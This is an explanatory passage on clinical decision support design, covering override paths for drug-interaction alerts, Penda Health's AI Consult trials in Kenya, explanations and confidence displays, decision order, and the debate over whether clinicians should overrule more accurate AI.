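Some hospitals use a near-hard stop, which clinicians can get past only with considerable effort. In *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, a physician who wanted to prescribe a forbidden drug combination had to contact a pharmacist for a password that changed daily. Physicians still overrode 65% of the alerts. Having to request a password ensured that they knew about the objection, which clicking "continue" does not, but did not make them agree with it.

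The best-known warning about this approach comes from a randomised trial that Strom and colleagues published in 2010. Their near-hard stop changed what doctors prescribed, but the trial ended early because the alert had delayed some patients' treatment. A barrier strong enough to stop a careless doctor also delays treatment for patients whose doctors have good reason to go ahead.

Showing fewer alerts may protect patients better than making each one harder to dismiss. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* describes a randomised trial in nine intensive care units. When the software warned only about drug interactions considered high-risk, staff gave patients 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations. But switching off all alerts would be a mistake, because the evidence review *Making Healthcare Safer IV* concludes with moderate confidence that ordering systems with decision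 support reduce medication errors, even though clinicians often override the alerts.

### What an override path needs

The override deserves as much design work as the alert itself, and it has to be quick. A doctor who gets 40 alerts in a shift and spends 20 seconds dismissing each one loses about 13 minutes, and will learn to click without reading. A hospital can reasonably require more effort to override an alert that is both rare and usually right.

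The override path also needs an exception for emergencies. Requiring a pharmacist's password may be tolerable on a weekday afternoon but not at 3 a.m. with a patient in shock. The software could let the doctor proceed at once and send the case to a pharmacist for review immediately afterwards. This protects less against hasty errors, but it avoids delays like those that ended Strom and colleagues' trial.

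If the software prompts users for a reason when they override an alert, the options should separate cases that an override rate counts together. "I am following this advice another way" should not count as an override. "The alert is wrong", "the alert is right but this patient is an exception" and "this is someone else's decision" need different fixes. Users' typed comments on the blood-pressure alert showed that some thought another physician should decide and that some patients could not tolerate the recommended drug, which a fixed list of reasons would have missed.

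Finally, the reasons for overrides have to reach someone who can change the alert. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that reminded physicians to check a newly admitted patient's home medicines. It went off if they opened that part of the record before the pharmacist had finished with it. Every physician who dismissed it was right to do so, and training would not have reduced the override rate, so the hospital had to fix the alert.

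### How AI Consult took shape

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree and often has no specialist to consult. Penda's AI Consult uses OpenAI's LLM GPT-4o to check the officer's notes for mistakes and omissions. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. AI Consult displayed a yellow box with an instruction to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

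*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how the design changed. In the first version, from February 2024, officers had to click a button to get feedback. Penda's staff reviewed 100 cases and found no unsafe advice, but officers used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct suggestions. Relying on officers to ask for feedback has a built-in weakness, since an officer who is sure that a baby has a cold has no reason to ask.

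The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background and returns one of three signals. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means moderate concerns, which the officer can open or ignore. A red signal brings up a warning that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she doesn't have to change her decision. The design therefore combines passive notices with a soft stop and has no hard stop.

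Penda first considered checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then the officer had usually explained the plan, and it was awkward to take it back. So the team decided instead to run the check whenever the officer finished typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis, and moved to another.

This caused a fault that appeared only in testing. If a red warning about an earlier field popped up while an officer was halfway through her clinical notes, the software treated her click to acknowledge it as a sign that she had finished the notes. It then checked the half-written text, found it incomplete and could show another red warning. Engineers fixed the fault by changing the software so that acknowledging a warning no longer counted as finishing the notes.

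The team set thresholds mostly by rewriting the instructions and examples they gave the model. They kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, because later decisions depend on them. Early versions also showed red for gaps in the patient's history. Those alerts were reasonable, but staff in a busy clinic could not realistically be thorough enough to resolve them all, so the team relaxed the rule.

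Without the green tick, officers waited in case a warning was still on its way. After the launch, staff who watched officers at work found that the system had slowed because so many people were using it at once, and engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also preferred GPT-4o to models that reason at greater length because those models were slower.

### Fewer errors in the notes

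Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given about half of its officers access to AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had the tool. In the main study period, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits.

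The raters saw only the written record, and AI Consult prompts officers to write more. By the end of the study, notes were about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other group. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore be better recording of the same care. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

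The study also measured how often officers left a red warning unresolved. At first, this happened in 35% to 40% of visits, whether or not the officer could see the warnings. Penda then coached officers, appointed enthusiastic colleagues at each clinic to help and told each officer how she compared with her peers. The rate then fell to 20% in the AI group but stayed at about 40% in the other group. The coaching probably helped, but Penda had made the software faster and more reliable shortly before, so the drop can't be attributed to coaching alone.

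One infant's death illustrates why reliable display of alerts matters. The child came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and the model produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another breathing check. Early in the rollout, when this happened, red alerts did not always appear on screen, and nobody knows whether the officer saw these.

The colours did carry information, since raters found treatment errors in 68% of the visits where the final treatment signal was red and in 34% where it was green. Red was therefore right far more often than the sepsis alarm, although the comparison is rough because the raters were looking for any meaningful error, not one disease. The figure for green is more worrying, because an officer who took the tick to mean that her treatment was sound would have been wrong about a third of the time, by the raters' standard.

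### The randomised trial

Another test, designed to measure patient outcomes, followed almost at once. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. They counted *treatment failure* within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Physicians who did not know which officers had the tool judged each case.

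Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The difference was not statistically significant. Expert reviewers again rated the AI group's diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly. The tool cost about four cents per patient.

The published odds ratio seems to contradict the raw counts. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 1.08, slightly against AI. The published ratio, which is adjusted for clinic and clinical officer, is 0.77, meaning the adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower with AI.

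The likely reason is that the two groups were distributed very unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the clinics with many AI patients, perhaps because people there were sicker, the AI group would look worse for reasons unrelated to the tool. An imbalance like this can even reverse a study's result.

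| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 10 of 250 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 2 of 250 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 32 of 1,250 (2.6%) | 20 of 1,250 (1.6%) |

AI does better at each clinic but worse in total because most of the AI patients went to the clinic with more failures. Agweyu and colleagues do not give failure rates by clinic, so this explanation of their result is an inference. Differences between officers could also have contributed, since a few busy officers with many failures have a large effect on the raw totals.

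The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it does not show that AI Consult helped. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are consistent with a large benefit, no effect or a slight harm. Michigan Public reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" and noted that it was not statistically significant. A reader could easily miss that, before adjustment, there were slightly more failures with the tool than without it.

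The trial was also too small to settle the matter. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from software that comments on notes. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover regardless of what the officer writes down, so even a real reduction in errors may prevent few failures within two weeks.

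### Good advice that officers did not follow

The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 71.6%.

Advice can be "safe and appropriate" even when the alert was unnecessary, since advice to record a patient's temperature is nearly always safe. Officers rejected the advice outright in 232 cases, but the panel found 716 responses unjustified, so officers must have followed the advice fully or in part in at least 484 of those. The usual problem was probably that they did some of what the alert advised but left out something the panel thought important. The panel also had time to think and no patients waiting,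 whereas Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour.

Even so, the pattern differs from the laboratory experiments, in which clinicians often accepted wrong advice. Part of the difference may come from how researchers count acceptance. In the study of ear images, clinicians naming a disease from a photograph could only accept or reject the AI's answer, and they switched to it in 79% of disagreements. A treatment plan has several parts, so a clinician can follow some of the advice and not the rest. If following some of it counts as acceptance, the Kenyan officers accepted the advice in 77% of cases.

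Effort could explain much of the rest. Changing an answer in an experiment takes a click, but in a clinic it may mean examining a child again or sending a patient for a test. In the earlier Penda study, officers with AI Consult spent a median of 16 minutes on a visit, compared with 13 for the others, and the gap widened as the number of checks grew. Researchers could test this explanation by grouping red alerts according to the work each requires. If effort is the obstacle, officers should follow advice to change a dose far more often than advice to retake a history.

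Timing may matter too. Some officers wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, when a warning could do little good. Penda chose when to trigger warnings by trial and error, and it could now randomly assign officers to get the same advice earlier or later.

Encouragement may also matter, because officers left fewer warnings unresolved after Penda began coaching them, while the trial added no incentives to use the tool. A trial that assigned some clinics to coaching and others to the software alone would separate the effect of coaching from the effect of the technical repairs. Penda should be careful with the rankings, though, because an officer who correctly rejects a bad red alert raises her "left in red" rate just as much as one who ignores a good alert. If managers compare her with her peers on that rate, she has a reason to give in to bad alerts. Penda could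 review a sample of unresolved warnings, as the trial's panel did, and leave the justified ones out of her score.

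## Explanations, confidence displays and the order of decisions

A clinician who sees a warning has to decide whether it is right, often within a minute or two. Many designers try to help by attaching an explanation, and regulators have encouraged them. The case for explanations as a safeguard runs like this:

1. An explanation reveals the basis of the AI's advice.
2. Clinicians can judge whether that basis is sound.
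3. They therefore accept good advice and reject bad advice.
4. So explanations keep clinicians in control of the decision.

People use the word "explanation" for several different things. Suppose a program reports that a patient probably has pneumonia. It could highlight the part of the X-ray that most affected its output, which describes how the program works. It could point to the patient's fever and cough, which are evidence about the patient independent of the program. Or it could display that it was right in 88 of the last 100 such cases at this hospital, which is evidence of its past performance. A doctor can check a fever at the bedside but can't check a claim about the program's internal workings in the same way.

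### What an explanation reveals

Many medical AI models are "black boxes", meaning nobody can usefully follow how they get from input to output. The usual remedy is a *post hoc* explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards by approximating the model. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* cautions against requiring such explanations by law. An approximation can describe a model well across thousands of patients and still be wrong for the one the doctor is treating.

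For scans, the explanation is often a heat map, a coloured overlay showing which areas affected the output most. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a comparison in which heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease on chest X-rays. The maps may have misrepresented the models, or the models may have relied on something outside the diseased area. A doctor looking at a single map can't tell which. Even an accurate map doesn't show which features within the highlighted area affected the output.

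Different explanation methods can also give different reasons for the same output. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman (2026) showed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia a tool that warns up to eight hours before a patient deteriorates. When the tool correctly warned about one patient, the main factor from one method matched the vital sign that set off the hospital's alarm, but none of the other method's factors did.

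LLMs write their own explanations in fluent prose that reads like a colleague's reasoning, but these explanations may not describe how the model reached its answer.

### Spotting a bad basis

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether clinicians recognise when an AI prediction has a bad basis. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read real cases of acute respiratory failure, with X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw three cases with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps.

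The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. The table shows the change in clinicians' accuracy, in percentage points, compared with working without AI.

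| | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

When the models were biased, heat maps improved clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the study doesn't rule out a modest benefit. But even a 7-point improvement would have left clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were without AI.

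A heat map over the spine helps clinicians only if they understand that the colours mark what the model used, which training might teach them. The clinicians also saw only three biased predictions each, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. An engineer who looked through 500 maps from elderly patients would probably see that the model was responding to bone. Heat maps may therefore be more useful for auditing a model before a hospital installs it than for making decisions about one patient.

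### Sorting good advice from bad

Written reasoning might be easier to judge than a coloured overlay. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and a scan. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

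Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists catch its errors, but their figures leave room for doubt. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't, so the radiologists who saw reasoning also got better advice. In cases where the model's correctness was the same in every format, the radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning and 89.6% with a diagnosis alone, and the benefit of reasoning was not significant. A separate analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured reasoning.

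The radiologists followed 30% of wrong diagnoses when they saw the reasoning and between 25% and 31% when they saw only a diagnosis, so any benefit from the reasoning probably came from their accepting more correct advice. They followed wrong advice most often when they saw the list of five. When its first diagnosis was wrong, they chose it anyway in 63% to 80% of cases, perhaps because a long list discouraged them from thinking of a sixth possibility.

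### Testing instead of explaining

Some critics would stop relying on explanations as a safeguard. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, describe how explanation methods can fail in decisions about individual patients. They recommend instead testing models thoroughly on data from the places where developers built them and from elsewhere. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that medicine has long managed without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked.

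The aspirin comparison is good but limited. Unlike the pneumonia algorithm described earlier, a tablet does not stop working when it moves to another hospital. Doctors also had plenty of evidence that aspirin relieved pain, while very few AI devices have results on patient outcomes. London's argument supports using a black box that has passed proper tests, which many current products have not.

Defenders of explanation reply that testing is not enough either. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) argues that even rigorous clinical validation cannot prevent a loss of control. A model that is right 95% of the time may still use another patient's blood result in a particular case. Average accuracy won't reveal this error, but a screen listing the results the model used might. This is a strong reason to display a model's inputs, which is much easier than explaining how it works.

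Clinicians also need reasons they can share. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help them justify decisions in which AI played a part. However, the tool's record and evidence about the patient meet this need better than an account of how the model works. A doctor who recommends a lung biopsy has to tell the patient why. A score of 0.83 gives the patient nothing to weigh, and a heat map gives little more. The patient can make better use of the facts that the spot has grown by 3 millimetres since last year and that about 20 in 100 people with similar scans turn out to have cancer. If the account of the model is only approximate, the doctor may also give the patient a reason that played no part in the tool's advice.

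### When explanations stop mattering

Participants in Rahman's interviews were not very concerned when explanations disagreed, as long as the warning itself was accurate. They would examine the patient anyway. Rahman concludes that explanations matter most when a tool is new, particularly to junior staff and in complicated cases, and matter less as clinicians become familiar with it.

That is plausible, but none of the 14 clinicians had used an AI-driven tool and nobody followed them over time, so they were partly predicting their own behaviour. If they are right, explanations are a poor long-term safeguard, because after a year of good warnings few people will still read the explanations that could show the tool has started to go wrong. The participants also trusted explanations more when these matched their own thinking, so a doctor who makes the same mistake as the tool is likely to find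 its explanation convincing.

Designers could instead show information that helps with the decision itself. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) built eight kinds of cue for treating sepsis, including unusual features of the case and what other clinicians had done, and asked 25 physicians to think aloud while using them. Some cues led physicians to consider alternatives or resolve contradictions in the case. When a doctor receives a recommendation with an explanation, she also has to evaluate the AI. A reminder that the patient's heart failure limits how much fluid is safe to give contributes directly to the plan, and the doctor can confirm it in the record. A think-aloud study can show how physicians use such cues, but not whether their patients do better.

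### The FDA's test of independent review

US law makes a good deal depend on whether clinicians can review the basis of advice. Since 2016 it has excluded some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued in January, sets out how the agency interprets the exclusion. The law firm Covington lists four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

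- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables them to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

A program that suggests a drug from a patient's history and cites the relevant guideline may fall outside device regulation, but a program that reads X-rays cannot, even if it provides good heat maps.

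For software that qualifies, the exclusion replaces the FDA's review with the clinician's. Ghassemi and colleagues warned against this kind of exchange, in which a display of reasons takes the place of independent testing. The last criterion also concerns what the software is meant to make possible, and the junior doctor with 30 summaries to sign won't review the sources for each one even though she could.

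Under the guidance, companies should put the details that matter to the decision first, avoid overloading the reader, and base recommendations on "well-understood and accepted sources" such as clinical guidelines. These steps are meant to make review realistic, but Covington notes that the guidance doesn't directly address AI. An LLM can cite a sound guideline and misapply it, and a doctor who checks only that the guideline exists will miss the error.

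In its 2022 guidance, the FDA placed software for time-critical decisions outside the criterion on recommendations. In the new version, it deals with such software under the criterion on independent review, because a clinician in a hurry may be unable to examine the basis of the advice. This is a better reason, but the practical result is much the same, since such software generally remains a device. The FDA still doesn't define "time-critical". A warning of cardiac arrest within minutes surely qualifies, but a company selling a tool that gives eight hours' notice would have to guess whether its tool does.

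The FDA also relaxed its position on software that offers a single recommendation. It previously wanted a list of options, but now says it won't enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The experiment with radiologists suggests that this change removed little protection, since a list of five diagnoses made them more likely to follow a wrong answer.

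### What a confidence figure means

Many tools display a confidence score, and six of Rahman's 14 participants wanted to see a tool's level of certainty or potential bias. The score is useful only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that it matches how often the tool is right. When a calibrated tool gives a score of 80%, it is correct four times in five.

The next table compares two invented tools. Each handles 1,000 cases and shows the same confidence figures.

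| Confidence shown | Cases | Correct with tool A | Correct with tool B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 600 | 570 (95%) | 510 (85%) |
| 70% | 300 | 210 (70%) | 180 (60%) |
| 50% | 100 | 50 (50%) | 40 (40%) |

Tool A is calibrated and tool B is overconfident. Suppose a busy doctor double-checks only the 400 cases marked below 95%. With tool A, she reviews 140 of the 170 errors and misses 30, as she would expect from the confidence displayed. With tool B, she misses 90 and has no sign that anything is wrong.

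To be helpful, a confidence display must be calibrated and must also show higher figures for right answers than for wrong ones. Tool A is right in 830 of 1,000 cases, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it showed "83%" every time, but the doctor could not tell which cases to check.

An average can also hide a problem in a smaller group. Tool A's 600 high-confidence cases might consist of 500 adults and 100 children, with correct results for 485 of the adults (97%) and 85 of the children (85%). The tool would still be calibrated overall at 95%, but a paediatrician would see three times as many errors as the displayed confidence would suggest. A hospital therefore needs to check calibration on its own patients, group by group, and repeat the check whenever the software or the patient population changes.

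### A warning light for LLM advice

In a trial published in June 2026, a confidence display helped doctors who were using flawed advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians with training in AI to diagnose six written cases with or without two cues. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six. One cue showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and the other rated each recommendation with a number and a traffic light.

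Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the cues made no difference on the three sound recommendations, they raised scores on the flawed ones by about 15 points. In the team's earlier trial, planted errors lowered overall scores by 14 points, so the cues may have recovered around half of such a loss, though the comparison is rough because the two trials used different models. Physicians saw either both cues or neither, so the trial can't show which one helped.

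The traffic light's colour depended on how confident three LLMs were in the recommendation. Lahore University of Management Sciences, which registered the trial, names them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The software averaged their confidence ratings and showed red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if it reached 100%, and orange in between. GPT-5.1 had also produced the recommendation, while the other two models came from other companies.

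The researchers planted the errors in this trial, and GPT-5.1 would not normally have produced those recommendations, so it had a fair chance of detecting that they were wrong. When a model makes its own mistake, it may rate that mistake highly, and other models trained on similar text may do the same. The light would then turn orange or green when it should be red. The trial shows that physicians respond usefully to a good warning, but a hospital would still have to find out how often the light is right about errors that models make on their own. Green signals need particular attention, given how often Penda's reviewers found treatment errors in cases that AI Consult had marked with a green tick.

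### Thinking before seeing the advice

Another approach, *cognitive forcing*, adds an interface step that makes users think before they see or accept the AI's advice. In the best-known experiment (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), 199 people chose ingredient substitutions to cut the carbohydrate in meals. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to reveal it. These steps reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. The participants were not clinicians, and no patient depended on their choices.

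Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested the order of decisions with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional reading of an X-ray before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the system less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Recording a reading first didn't lengthen the task.

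Answering before seeing the tool's answer seems to reduce doctors' reliance on the tool whether it is right or wrong, which helps only in some circumstances. Suppose a doctor and a tool disagree in 100 cases, and the tool is right in 70 of them and the doctor in 30. If answering first makes the doctor 10 percentage points less likely to switch to the tool's answer, she misses seven corrections and avoids three errors. If the tool is right in only 30 of the disagreements, she misses three corrections and avoids seven errors. To choose the better order, a hospital needs to know whether the doctor or the tool is usually right when they disagree.

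Physicians who answer before seeing AI advice do still change their minds. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 US physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. They answered four questions, consulted GPT-4 after each one and could then revise their answer. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman. No group saw GPT-4's advice first, however, so the study can't show whether a different order would have worked better.

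Advice can also be more useful when it comes early. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic support in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards. A doctor's first idea affects what she asks. If she never considers a blood clot in the lung, she may not ask about a recent long flight, and advice that arrives after the patient has left won't supply the answer.

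In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested an AI assistant that showed doctors advice during the conversation. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The doctors working alone couldn't look anything up, which probably made the assistant seem more helpful than it would be in a real clinic.

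The researchers also recorded what the assistant would have suggested in the consultations where doctors couldn't see it. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors made the same mistake 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. The gap of 17 percentage points is a fairer estimate of over-reliance than the 55.8% alone, because some doctors would have made the error anyway. With so few cases, the gap could be due to chance.

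### Drafting a plan first in Kano

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) followed the draft-first order with real patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. Community health workers with a three-year diploma examined 660 patients and drafted a care plan for each. An LLM commented on the draft, and the worker could revise it. A physician then examined and treated the patient independently, so neither plan affected anyone's care. The physician later compared the two plans without knowing which was the revision.

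Workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and after 95% of visits they reported that the LLM had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the drafts, and the share was only about one percentage point lower in the revised plans, a difference that could be due to chance. Revised plans left out needed medicines slightly less often but contained more tests that the physicians considered useless. For example, the revisions added 27 tests for anaemia, of which one was positive.

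In a selected group of 59 patients, academic doctors who read only the notes judged errors to be 15.8 percentage points less common after revision. The physicians who had met the same patients put the improvement at 3.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the physicians may have known from talking to the patients that more aggressive treatment was unlikely to work. Studies that rely entirely on reviewers reading notes, as Penda's first one did, can't distinguish these possibilities.

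The study also measured how well workers told good advice from bad. The LLM suggested nearly four changes per patient. By the study's counts, workers followed 37% of the suggestions that brought their plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that took it further away. They were barely better than chance at choosing which to follow, even though they had first made their own plan. These figures depend on another LLM, GPT-5, to classify the suggestions, and the physician's plan was not always right. The study had no group that saw the LLM's advice first, so it is unknown whether drafting first helped.

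One problem was that the LLM had only what the worker had written down. When the researchers gave it the physician's record of symptoms and findings instead, its suggestions about laboratory tests improved, but those about drugs hardly changed. Workers could also misread good advice. In one case the advice was to make sure a malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

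Drafting a plan before seeing the AI's advice has a clear advantage because it leaves a record of what the clinician would have done alone. A hospital can use these records to count how often the advice corrected a plan and how often it made one worse, which it cannot do if clinicians always see the advice first.

### The price in time and goodwill

Extra steps and advice take time. Consultations in the Spanish simulation were 10.7% longer with the assistant. For a doctor who sees 30 patients a day for ten minutes each, that would add about half an hour a day. Most of the health workers in Kano thought the feedback justified the additional time, although 44% found it too wordy. However, they were not treating patients while others waited.

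A less obvious drawback is that clinicians may resent a step that protects patients and look for ways round it, for instance by typing "unwell" as a provisional diagnosis to make the advice appear. A satisfaction survey could then lead a hospital to remove its most effective safeguard. It could also lead a hospital to keep a tool that does little, since users may be delighted with such a tool, as the workers in Kano were.

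Friction in the wrong place also does harm. The Kano workers reported an LLM error after only 0.5% of visits, although more than half agreed in a final survey that the LLM sometimes made errors. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that having to explain each reported error may have put them off. A designer could let users report an error with a single click. The interface could require a provisional answer only for serious decisions that leave time to think, such as whether to operate, and not for every repeat prescription.

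## Who should have the final say when the AI is more accurate

Confidence displays, provisional answers and quick override buttons all leave the decision with the clinician. Patients may lose by this arrangement if the software alone makes fewer mistakes than a clinician using it. The argument against clinician override runs:

1. Health services owe patients the most accurate decision available.
2. On some tasks, AI alone is now more accurate than a clinician with AI.
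3. So on those tasks, letting clinicians override the AI harms patients.

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), an essay in *JAMA* by the former White House health adviser Ezekiel Emanuel and three colleagues, makes much the same case. They expect AI alone to do better than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI, at five tasks, including taking a history, choosing tests and managing chronic disease. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), one of the four runs an AI clinic company and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI. These interests are a reason to check their evidence closely, but not evidence that they are wrong.

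The American Medical Association disagrees. John Whyte, the association's chief executive, asks in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room. Many people would say no, but their answer is not evidence of whether a doctor or an LLM treats chest pain better.

### Clinicians, AI and both together

The best-known early comparison is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, the researchers gave 50 US physicians up to six written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. Graders scored the physicians' reasoning as well as their final diagnoses. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

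The physicians who scored 76% with access to GPT-4 may never have seen the answers that scored 92% for GPT-4 alone, so the gap does not necessarily measure the harm done by overruling the model. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several attempts, while the physicians typed whatever they liked. The score for GPT-4 alone also comes from only three runs through six cases.

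*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases to test a customised version of GPT-4 with 70 physicians. The AI analysed each case itself, listed where it agreed and disagreed with the physician, and criticised both analyses. Physicians averaged 85% if they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% using ordinary reference sources. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the physicians who used it. The better interface closed most of the gap between physicians and the AI alone, but did not put the physicians ahead.

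A newer system, MIRA, was clearly more accurate than physicians working without it. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested MIRA, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, inside a simulated hospital record system. MIRA questions a simulated patient by chat, orders tests and chooses treatment. The cases came from the records of real emergency patients with one of eight diagnoses. Across 311 cases, MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8%, four board-certified physicians 78.1%, and six other doctors, mostly junior, 71.1%.

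| Study | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 (median score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, customised GPT-4 (mean score) | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Ferber and colleagues, MIRA (correct diagnoses) | 78.1% | not tested | 87.8% |

The physicians compared with MIRA may not have worked as they would on a ward. They ordered about 28% of the blood tests that the patients had received during their actual care, while MIRA ordered 51%. Part of MIRA's lead may therefore come from the physicians ordering so few tests. Nobody in the study worked with MIRA's help, so the study can't show whether physicians would have improved its decisions or made them worse.

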